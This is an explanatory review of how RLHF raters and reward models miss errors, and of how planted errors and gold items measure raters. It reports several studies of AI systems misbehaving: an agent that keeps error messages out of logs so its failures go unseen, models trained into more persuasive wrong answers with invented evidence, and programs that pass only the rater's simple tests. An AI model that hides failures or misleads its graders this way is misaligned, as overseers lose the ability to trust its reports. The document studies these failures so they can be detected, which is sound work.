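- Few test pairs involve an error. Only 99 of the company's 5,000 late pairs contain one right and one wrong output, so a reward model that ranked all 99 backwards would lose just two percentage points.

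Wu used a better statistical test, comparing several reward models trained on clean labels with several trained on flipped ones, and could detect the flipping even when only 10% of labels were flipped. But a company that already had labels it knew to be clean would need the test less.

### Errors at the top of the scale

A reward model's mistakes about very good outputs matter more than its mistakes about bad ones, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make this precise. When training maximises the reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to

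starting probability × e^(score/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. A smaller β means harder optimisation. Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the starting model's outputs is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the reward model uses the same range of scores but may put outputs in the wrong order. The chance that the trained policy beats the starting model is then

win rate = ∫ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

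where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and g(u) is the true quality of an output with score u. The exponential gives high scores most of the weight. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of the scale has 63% of the weight and the entire bottom half has less than 1%.

Suppose one reward model is perfect, a second ranks the best fifth of outputs in reverse order, and a third does the same to the worst fifth. The formula gives these win rates:

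| β | Perfect | Best fifth reversed | Worst fifth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 82% | 98% |

Reversing the worst fifth does practically no harm. Reversing the best fifth does little harm at first, but with harder optimisation the win rate starts to fall even though the policy's scores keep rising, so a short trial run might miss the fault.

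Zhang and colleagues then tried to make reward models better at judging the best answers. They had an AI model write a rubric for each prompt and refine it by comparing two answers, either from a good model or from a stronger one. On 1,000 random training prompts, the original rubrics matched the judge's choice on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Agreement could fall below half because ties counted as mistakes. After four rounds of refinement with strong answers, agreement on the stronger model's pairs rose to 49.2%.

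Policies trained with the refined rubrics also did better. In the medical experiments, the win rate against a fixed rival was 21.7% with the original rubrics, 31.4% with rubrics refined using strong answers, and 34.4% when those answers came from a more varied set of models. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while the best rubrics delayed that decline.

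These results fit the theory imperfectly, because the most varied answers produced the best policy but slightly lower agreement on strong pairs (47.9%). The same AI model wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so part of the gain could reflect that model's biases. However, scores on a separate medical benchmark also improved.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study a simpler way to use a reward model: generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. With 64 outputs, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so a fault in that range could do serious damage without affecting the reward model's average accuracy much. But when they checked real reward models on several kinds of task, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. Ordinary ranking accuracy was also about as good as their special measure of the top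 scores at predicting where limiting the number of outputs would help. These failures are possible in theory but may not be common at this modest level of optimisation.

A reward model that judges the best outputs accurately can also become less reliable on them as the policy improves. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that new outputs increasingly fall where the reward model had little training data. Its method updates the reward model during training by treating the model's own above-average scores as approvals and its below-average scores as rejections. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. But because the method adds no outside judgement, it seems unlikely to correct an error that the reward model confidently scores as good work.

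### Different scores for equally good answers

In a late week, raters mostly choose between two correct outputs. If they pick the longer one 60% of the time, a reward model that fits these choices will score longer outputs about 0.4 points higher, even though both are correct.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues call this fault oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026). They asked for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner and scored several answers with a popular reward model. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, scored −1.3. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, scored −19.3, slightly lower than Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year. The model had apparently learned to reward something like fame as well as correctness.

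One proposal is to measure how often a reward model scores a better answer higher separately from how often it gives equally good answers the same score. Ordinary benchmarks mostly measure the first. In the Wimbledon example, with differences of up to three points counted as ties, the reward model got 83% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

Even a reward model that always ranks better answers higher can do badly on the second measure. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore group similar scores together and give each group a single reward. To decide which scores are similar, they run the reward model repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off and see how much each score changes. In training experiments on instruction-following and mathematics, the grouped rewards were never significantly worse than the original ones and often much better.

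This qualifies the earlier finding that a policy learns faster when rewards vary more. Variation helps when it separates better outputs from worse ones, but not when it separates equally good ones. However, if a subtle error scores only slightly below the correct answers, grouping may put it with them and remove its small penalty.

### Reward errors that do little harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which outputs become more likely as a policy learns, and find that a wrong score is usually harmless if it is still below the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy's average reward is 0.95 and a wrong invoice gets 0.6 when it should get 0. Training will still make that invoice less likely. This protection doesn't extend to an error that raters routinely approve, because its score will be close to that of a correct output.

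A wrong score can help training. If a mediocre output is much more common than the best one, training may first make the mediocre output more likely and then stall for a long time. Scoring the mediocre output too low avoids this. Raters who become stricter as serious errors disappear might therefore help by rejecting merely adequate work, provided that the policy sometimes produces something better.

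Shang and colleagues prove these results for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact training steps. They also tested versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted a language model's performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

Their analysis also covers outputs that the policy almost never produces. The score for such an output makes almost no difference to training, whether it is right or wrong. If the policy misreads a currency once in 10,000 outputs, even a reward model that correctly penalises the mistake will do little to remove it.

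## Which errors survive repeated rounds of training

Some errors survive training because the policy makes them too rarely to learn from them. Common errors can also survive if raters don't notice them. Training steers the policy away from outputs that raters reject, so over several rounds it removes the errors they catch and leaves most of those they miss. The remaining errors are harder to find, even when raters work as carefully as before.

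### Five rounds of training

Suppose the company's policy starts with two kinds of error, each in 10% of its outputs. Raters catch 90% of the *visible* errors, such as an invoice total that is plainly too high. They catch only 10% of the *hidden* ones, such as a contract summary that leaves out an important clause. In each round, training removes half of the errors that raters catch, so

share left after n rounds = starting share × (1 − hit rate/2)ⁿ

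The table gives errors as a share of all outputs. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Round | Visible errors | Hidden errors | All errors | Errors caught | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 9.5% | 15.0% | 5.9% | 39% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 12.1% | 3.6% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 2.4% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 8.1% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 18% |
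| 5 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 1.2% | 15% |

The errors that raters catch fall by 88%, but the true error rate falls by only 59%. If the company judged its policy by the caught errors, it would estimate the error rate at 1.2% when the true rate was 8.2%.

The overall hit rate drops from 50% to 15% even though the raters have not tired. Habituation could cause the same drop, so the company would have to measure the hit rate for each kind of error separately to know the cause. This selection may explain why the AI grader in Gupta and Joshi's review caught a smaller share of errors as the system it checked became stronger.

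The example optimistically assumes that the policy replaces every error it unlearns with a correct output. A policy that used to leave a missing figure blank might instead learn to fill in a plausible number. If half of the visible errors that training removes become hidden ones, hidden errors rise to 12.5% of outputs after three rounds and are still 11.8% after five. Raters would then catch errors in only 1.6% of outputs, so the company would still see a large improvement.

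### Errors behind a confident tone

The way a policy words an error can hide it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer cautiously or assertively, and did not show raters these instructions. The raters, recruited online, marked factual errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves.

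| Tone | Factual errors according to raters | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked the fewest errors in assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. Raters caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive answers and at most 57% of those in cautious ones. Both figures assume that every error the raters marked was real.

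The researchers knew what they were testing, and their percentages probably come from only about 6, 12 and 14 wrong outputs, so assertive answers may not contain more errors than others. But raters and researchers differed too much in the errors they found in assertive answers for small numbers alone to explain it.

Raters also gave assertive answers higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on such marks would probably learn to favour the assertive tone that hides errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators also relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

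### Errors that the rater cannot see

Raters miss other errors because they see only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

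Suppose the rater values a skipped installation at 0, a failed one at −5, and a failed one with a hidden error message at −6. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, the silent log seems to be worth

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6

An honest error message gets a reward of −5, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide its failures, the worst of the three outcomes. RLHF stops favoring hiding only when the rater thinks more than five in six silent logs come from hidden failures.

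The general argument starts from a rater who judges work by the average value of the events that could have produced what they see. RLHF then maximises how good the work looks, which is

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy. By the equation, the rater must overestimate its work more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*, though it doesn't require any intention to deceive. They call reduced underestimation *overjustification*, because the policy gives up something of real value to make its good work more obvious.

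Overjustification can happen when raters are too suspicious. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater doubts that it took place, the agent may learn to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Telling raters to trust the system less could therefore replace one fault with another.

The proof assumes unlimited feedback and a rater who always sees the same thing when the same events occur. It also assumes the rater doesn't know which policy produced the work. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hid failures could correct for this, and the problem would disappear.

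A developer who knows what raters believe can also correct for those beliefs. In four small simulations, this correction produced the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further but is also theoretical. In practice, developers rarely know what each rater imagines happened that the log doesn't show.

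### A test with real people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to spot. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

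Wen and colleagues trained the story model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one based on people's preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, out of an average of 34. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study also tended to write a few simple tests.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
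|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Reduced effort doesn't explain why people missed more errors in the programs from after training, since they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

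After training, the story model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs became more tangled, so people relied more on their own simple tests, which these programs often passed. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the full test set.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

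### What the replication changes

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the experiment gave the story model little chance to learn the truth. The training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), less than a tenth of the average length. Using another AI model, they estimated that the shortened text was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. The story model could therefore do little to raise its reward except argue more persuasively.

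Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but provided the full stories, used a newer language model and let it reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for much of the difference.

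They did not repeat the other two set-ups or the tests with people. The new model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody knows whether people would find those errors harder to spot than before.

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers defend their set-up as realistic. They point out that many companies shorten texts to save computing power, and that human raters don't have time to check long sources. The argument about time has some force, since a story of 5,000 tokens takes perhaps 15 minutes to read and the raters had three minutes. But a company would hardly ask a policy questions about a story the policy couldn't read.

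The critique is still consistent with a narrower claim. RLHF can make a policy more persuasive without making it more accurate when true and merely plausible answers earn the same reward and the policy can't find the right answer. When the policy can find the right answer and earns more reward for it, training may improve accuracy instead.

The programming result looks more reliable, because the policy received most of the problems in full. But the code truncated about a third of them and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

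Later work is consistent with the original claim but doesn't settle it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of a model's responses with top marks to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, vague wording and unverified claims became more common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that recent AI outputs on very hard tasks are often extremely misleading, and that AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells them to look for it. These observations come from working with the systems and don't show that RLHF is the cause.

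### When hidden errors shrink and when they grow

Whether hidden errors eventually disappear depends on how raters treat them compared with correct outputs. Suppose raters approve 95% of correct outputs and 10% of visible errors, and that the reward is the approval rate. If each kind of error again starts at 10% of outputs, the earlier formula for the best possible policy, with its weights of e^(score/β), gives these levels of hidden errors (a smaller β means harder optimisation):

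| Hidden errors that raters approve | Share of outputs at β = 0.1 | Share of outputs at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 97% | 13.2% | 25.4% |

When raters approve 90% of hidden errors, they are slightly harder on them than on good work, and enough training nearly removes these errors. At 95%, the labels don't distinguish hidden errors from good work, and hidden errors become a little more common only because they take up some of the share that visible errors lose. At 97%, stronger optimisation makes hidden errors more common. Confident wrong answers could easily fall into this last group if raters sometimes reject correct answers for sounding hesitant.

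Small differences in approval therefore matter a great deal. To distinguish a 97% approval rate from 95% with reasonable confidence, a company would need well over a thousand judgements of each kind of output, all on questions with known answers.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with an automatic lie detector could make models either honest or evasive, depending partly on how many lies the detector caught.

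Repeated training is safer when the mistakes are in the reward model and the raters can still recognise them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of training with a large reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the large model judged new outputs from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a smaller reward model on those judgments. The policy exploited the smaller model's mistakes less as the rounds went on, but some exploitation remained at the end. For most methods, the gains in quality faded after three rounds.

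In this harmless version of the loop, new labels correct old mistakes and progress gradually levels off. But Wolf and colleagues treated the stand-in's judgments as the truth, so their simulated raters couldn't overlook anything. With real raters, the same procedure would also make the reward model better at reproducing the raters' blind spots.

### Checks that do not rely on raters

A company can look for errors without relying on raters to notice them. Software can recalculate an invoice or run a program on thousands of inputs. Outcomes can also expose errors, as when a customer disputes a bill or a forecast turns out wrong. If developers use these results in training, the feedback can include errors that raters missed.

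The benefit depends on which errors a check catches. Suppose the company adds a check that catches half of the hidden errors at random, while raters still catch 10%. After five rounds, 2.0% of outputs contain hidden errors, instead of the 7.7% expected without the check. If the check instead catches every error of some kinds and none of the others, and the two groups are equally common at the start, 4.0% of outputs still contain hidden errors, nearly all of the kinds it can't detect. The programming experiment illustrates the danger, because its reward came from only the two easiest automatic tests for each problem.

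An AI judge may share the weaknesses of the model being trained. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that when models had failed to improve a flawed answer on their own, they were also less accurate at judging answers to that request. Users' comments can supply information that such a judge lacks, but a satisfied user may not have noticed the error. Chandna and colleagues doubt the story experiment but accept that training on users' feedback has created incentives to mislead people in real products.

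Outcome data is most useful when people discover errors quickly and record them. A customer may dispute a wrong invoice within weeks, but a clause missing from a contract summary may matter only if the parties disagree years later. By then the company will have replaced the model many times. If a manager follows bad strategic advice, nobody sees what better advice would have achieved.

In such cases, the company can ask experts to spend much longer on a random sample of approved outputs. Hidden errors aren't necessarily rare just because reviewers catch few. After the five rounds in the example, 500 random approvals would contain about 35 errors. With more time, experts could find the clause missing from a summary by reading the whole contract. More time with a log wouldn't help them find a failed installation if the agent had removed the error message, so they would need to inspect the computer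 itself.

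## Planting errors to keep raters alert and to measure them

Experts who reread random approvals spend many hours for each error they find. A company can learn about its raters more cheaply from errors it already knows about. A *planted error* is a wrong output that the company puts into a rater's queue on purpose. It can do three jobs:

- It makes errors more common in the queue, so raters expect to find some.
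- It lets the company give honest feedback, because the right answer is known in advance.
- It reveals the raters' hit rate.

Planting errors to keep raters alert interferes with planting them to measure how raters normally perform. It takes many planted errors to change what raters expect, and raters who expect errors behave differently. To measure their normal behavior, the company should plant only a few errors and tell nobody the results. If it uses one large batch for both purposes, it will learn how well its raters do when errors are common, which may be much better than they do in an ordinary week.

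### Airports, exams and crowdsourcing

Many airports use a system called *threat image projection*, which inserts recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that airports use it to show screeners more threats, give them feedback and find those who miss too many. At many European airports, a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

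It is hard to say how much this improves detection of real threats, because American performance data are classified. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that didn't. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging.

Some exam boards similarly mix essays that senior examiners have already marked into markers' queues. A board can stop a marker whose marks stray too far from the agreed ones.

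In crowdsourcing, companies pay many people online to label data and test them with *gold items*, which have known answers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) call this the most common form of quality control. Gold items are expensive to write by hand, so some companies make *programmatic gold* by corrupting data they know to be correct. The invented company could change the total on a correct invoice from $204 to $225, and make similar changes to hundreds of other invoices.

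Google's patent *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes another way to choose gold items, using workers' answers and how accurate those workers are. The system later drops items that are old or too subjective, and it can calculate what share of the queue should be gold. This method seems less suitable for catching rare errors, because a set built from workers' answers will contain few errors that workers can't see.

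### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets. According to Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of them, an occasional burst of frequent targets with feedback, increased the number of rare targets that people found. Making people answer more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together.

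*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Wolfe's team in which volunteers searched 1,000 X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. The team inserted ten blocks of 40 extra X-rays, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback on those. The volunteers then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. But they also raised more false alarms, because the extra blocks had lowered their criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell X-rays with a target from those without, stayed about the same.

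Chen and Howe cite two later studies in which bursts also improved sensitivity, one of airport screeners and the other of specialists who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. But the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials. If it faded as quickly for a rater who spends three minutes on each output, it would last about two hours.

Chen and Howe also read the 2007 results a little more favorably than Peltier and Becker do. In their account, people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. But showing a water bottle in 44% of the pictures didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Frequent targets seem to help only when they resemble the rare ones.

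### Scattering the planted errors

Becker and colleagues ran four experiments on *probe trials*, which are extra trials with a known target, scattered among the ordinary ones. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. They got no feedback on the 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. One group also saw 50 probes, each containing a T, which the software circled in red after the student answered. Another group saw its 50 extra displays in a single block, and half of them contained a T. Both methods raised the hit rate on ordinary displays by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed at about 1%.

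In the next experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. The probes helped most with a letter that appeared in all of them, a little with a letter that appeared in a fifth of them, and not at all with a letter that never appeared.

Eye tracking in a third experiment suggests why. With probes, the students looked earlier at items that resembled the letter they had seen in most of the probes, but they did not look at more items before giving up. The hit rate rose from 68% to 76%, and the share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 18% to 13%.

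If a company plants only wrong invoice totals, its raters may learn to check the totals. They will catch more of the planted errors, and probably more real mistakes of the same kind, but they may be no better at noticing that a contract summary leaves out a clause. The company would see its measured hit rate rise and could easily conclude, wrongly, that its raters had become better at catching errors in general.

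The fourth experiment removed the feedback for about half of 81 students. Probes still helped the students without feedback find the letter that appeared in most of the probes, but only students who got feedback became better at finding the letter that appeared in the other fifth. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. Feedback still helps, because people who miss a probe and aren't told have no reason to change their expectations, and students without feedback missed about 30% of the probes.

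Becker and colleagues suspect that probes improve sensitivity, since hits rose and false alarms did not, but this is hard to establish when false alarms are so rare. For someone with a 1% false-alarm rate, a lower criterion that raises the hit rate from 68% to 76% would raise false alarms only to about 1.8%. False alarms also stay low because people seldom mistake an L for a T once they look at it properly, whereas a correct output from a language model can keep looking wrong for much longer.

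### Planted errors or a second reader

Chen and Howe tested planted targets in a task where innocent things do look suspicious. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. Chen and Howe asked whether it would be better to have one reader and use the time saved to show extra images that always contain a target. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The students who took part knew about the extra images, because a hospital couldn't add them secretly.

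When the target was a faint letter on a noisy background, the single readers with planted targets probably found more targets than the pairs did, with weak evidence of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe then used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. The single readers again found more targets, but their false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%, and their sensitivity was no better. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

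The study had only 14 first readers, so it could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity. It also compared planted errors with a strong alternative, a second reader and a referee. For a company with one rater per output, the relevant comparison is between planted errors and nothing, and the earlier experiments suggest that planted errors are better if the company can tolerate the extra false alarms.

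### Telling people that they miss too much

Telling raters that they are missing errors, whether or not it's true, would be easier than planting errors. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which researchers falsely told people they had missed a target on 20% of the trials where they had correctly answered that there was none. People found more targets afterwards but also raised more false alarms. In Kunar and colleagues' mammogram study, invented messages that people were missing too many cancers had the same two effects. Invented messages that they were doing better than average had no detectable effect.

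Kunar and colleagues also asked people to sign a pledge to do their best. The pledge reduced misses when people searched for letters but not when they searched for cancers, perhaps because people already cared about finding cancers. Checking invoices may be more like searching for letters, so a pledge might help there, and it is very easy to try.

The evidence on rewards is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* mentions one experiment in which paying more for correct detections restored people's ability to find rare targets, and two with contradictory findings. Larger rewards did help in its own experiments, where people earned only points towards a £25 lottery.

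Lying to raters is a poor long-term policy, because raters who find out have good reason to ignore all later feedback. Planted errors let the company truthfully tell a rater, "You approved this invoice, and the total is wrong." *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports a 7% improvement in how accurately people drew boxes around objects after the researchers refined a system of gold items that showed workers how they were doing.

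The company should probably limit this feedback to gold items. Feedback on every ordinary output could make raters miss more errors, as it did in search experiments. Caruso and colleagues suggest that bursts of frequent targets work partly because people get feedback only during the bursts, and they use those trials to judge how common targets are overall.

### A field experiment with 290 labellers

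Epping and colleagues tested gold items on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. One third of the images were gold items with feedback, and only scores on these items counted towards the prizes, which went up to $30. The other two-thirds came without feedback, and the share of them showing a cancerous cell was always 20%.

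The researchers set the share of cancerous cells among the gold items at either 20% or 50%. They also had some participants answer yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was cancerous.

When 20% of the gold items were cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When 50% of the gold items were cancerous, they missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, so the two rates were much closer together. These changes occurred even though cancerous cells rose only from 20% to 30% of all the cells they saw.

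Expectations may be only part of the reason. A participant who called every cell healthy would score 80% on the first set of gold items but only 50% on the second, so misses also lowered scores more on the balanced set. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. A company may not mind, since it would get both effects.

Epping and colleagues then combined nine judgements of each image. When 20% of the gold items were cancerous, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaged probability estimates missed far fewer, because they include the suspicions of people who think cancer is possible but would answer "no".

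The researchers also corrected the probabilities with a formula that turns a stated probability p into a new one, f:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α × ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

They chose α and β so that the corrected probabilities fit the known answers to the gold items. With α = 1 and β = 1.7, for example, 36% becomes about 75%, and 5% becomes 22%. The correction raises the probability above 50% for images that the group was unsure about, but not for images that it thought were healthy.

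This correction worked badly on individual answers but well on group averages. When the researchers corrected each person's answers separately, misses rose to nearly 60% in the condition with 20% cancerous gold items, because each person had judged too few gold items for a stable correction. Averaging the corrected answers helped little, and the averages were still far too low. About three-quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous. A second correction, applied to the group averages, cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

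Finally, Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images with known answers. The networks largely reproduced the labellers' mistakes. Those trained on labels from the balanced condition missed fewer cancerous cells. In the other condition, networks trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest. A network trained on the combined yes-or-no answers missed 24% of cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in its training labels, so training removed a little of the bias. However, the networks' probabilities were less reliable than the labels they learned from.

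This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of gold items can affect a model trained on human labels. But a prevalence of 20% is far from rare, the task used a single type of image, and the participants had chosen to compete. The company might also find the correction more useful than the balanced gold items. The correction requires only enough gold items to estimate two numbers, whereas changing raters' expectations at a 1% error rate could take thousands of them.

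### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Suppose the company plants 200 errors and its raters catch 100. The hit rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 57%. If the raters also catch 50 real errors, the company can estimate how many there were:

real errors = confirmed real catches / hit rate = 50 / 0.5 = 100

So about 50 real errors got through. The uncertainty in the hit rate alone gives a range of 88 to 116 for the total number of real errors. Software engineers use the same method, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain after a round of testing.

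When raters reject one of the policy's own outputs, someone has to check whether it is actually wrong. The habituated raters described earlier reject 248 of these outputs in a late week, but only 50 are wrong. At three minutes each, an expert could reread all 248 in about 12 hours.

It is tempting to skip that step and work from the rejection rate R, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

error rate = (R − F) / (H − F)

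With a rejection rate of 2.48%, a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, this gives the correct error rate, 1%. But if the company had estimated the false-alarm rate at 1.5%, it would have calculated an error rate of 2%, and if it had estimated 2.5%, the result would have been negative. Even a small mistake in the false-alarm rate ruins the estimate when real errors are so rare.

The method also depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. If raters catch 50% of the planted errors but only 25% of 200 real ones, they will catch 50 real errors and miss 150. The company, assuming a 50% catch rate, would estimate that they had missed only 50.

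The threats planted in airport screening images can look unrealistic. At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and 34% of the images were rated unrealistic. In some, a bomb appeared to pass through another object. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where nobody would try to hide it. Images of loose items in trays were rated unrealistic much more often (65%) than images of bags (8%). Real threats are probably harder to find than planted ones, so screeners probably catch fewer than 88% of them. But screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in a certification test, so the scores are still useful for comparing screeners.

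Real errors would make the most realistic planted errors, but their difficulty depends on where the company finds them. Errors that raters caught tend to be easy, and errors that customers reported after a rater had approved the output tend to be hard. A random sample of all outputs would give a representative mix, but at a 1% error rate experts would have to read about 20,000 outputs to find 200 errors. To save expert time, the company could manufacture most of the planted errors and include a few dozen real ones from expert audits. If raters catch a much larger share of the manufactured errors than of the real ones, the manufactured ones are too easy.

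The company should also work out a hit rate for each kind of error, because the overall rate depends on the mix of errors it plants. If raters catch 90% of wrong totals and 10% of missing clauses, their overall rate is 50% when the company plants equal numbers of each, and 82% when nine in ten planted errors are wrong totals.

### How many to plant

The right number of planted errors depends on the job. The table shows how different numbers would affect one of the company's late weeks, which has 10,000 outputs and 100 real errors.

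| Errors planted | Share of the queue that is wrong | Extra reading, at 3 minutes each | Margin of error for a 50% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 30 minutes | ±31 points |
| 200 | 2.9% | 10 hours | ±7 points |
| 1,000 | 10% | 50 hours | ±3 points |
| 2,375 | 20% | 119 hours | ±2 points |

Measuring raters takes few planted errors. If the company planted ten a week for 20 weeks and gave raters no feedback on them, it could estimate their normal hit rate to within seven points while hardly changing what they see. But it would have to wait months for the answer, and the hit rate might change in the meantime. It also couldn't measure individual raters precisely. If 20 raters shared the 200 planted errors, each would get ten, and the margin of error for each person would be about 31 points.

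Changing raters' expectations takes many more planted errors. To return the error rate to its early level of 20%, the company would have to plant 2,375 errors a week, and raters would spend nearly a fifth of their time on outputs that the policy didn't produce. Fewer may be enough, since Epping and colleagues changed people's behaviour by raising the overall prevalence from 20% to 30%. Nobody seems to have tested how far the error rate has to rise from 1% to change raters' behaviour.

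Epping and colleagues recommend using one set to measure raters, with the same error rate as the real work, and another to collect feedback, with whatever error rate produces the best labels. At a 1% error rate, a self-contained measurement set with 200 errors would need 19,800 outputs known to be correct. Planting a few errors in the ordinary queue achieves much the same measurement, because the policy's own outputs, which are mostly correct, take the place of those 19,800.

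### How raters recognise planted errors

Checco and colleagues showed how workers could cooperate to identify gold items. Each worker installs a browser plug-in that turns every question into a short code and sends it to a shared server, which counts how often workers have seen each question. Because gold sets are small, companies show each gold item to many workers, so these items come up more often than ordinary ones. Once the counts fall into two distinct groups, the plug-in flags the questions that are probably gold.

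Programmatic gold doesn't solve this, because similar questions get similar codes. The server can still group a hundred invoices that differ by one number.

In an experiment, workers with the plug-in spent more time on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. But if people take extra care over gold items, the share of errors they catch on those items overstates the share of ordinary errors they catch.

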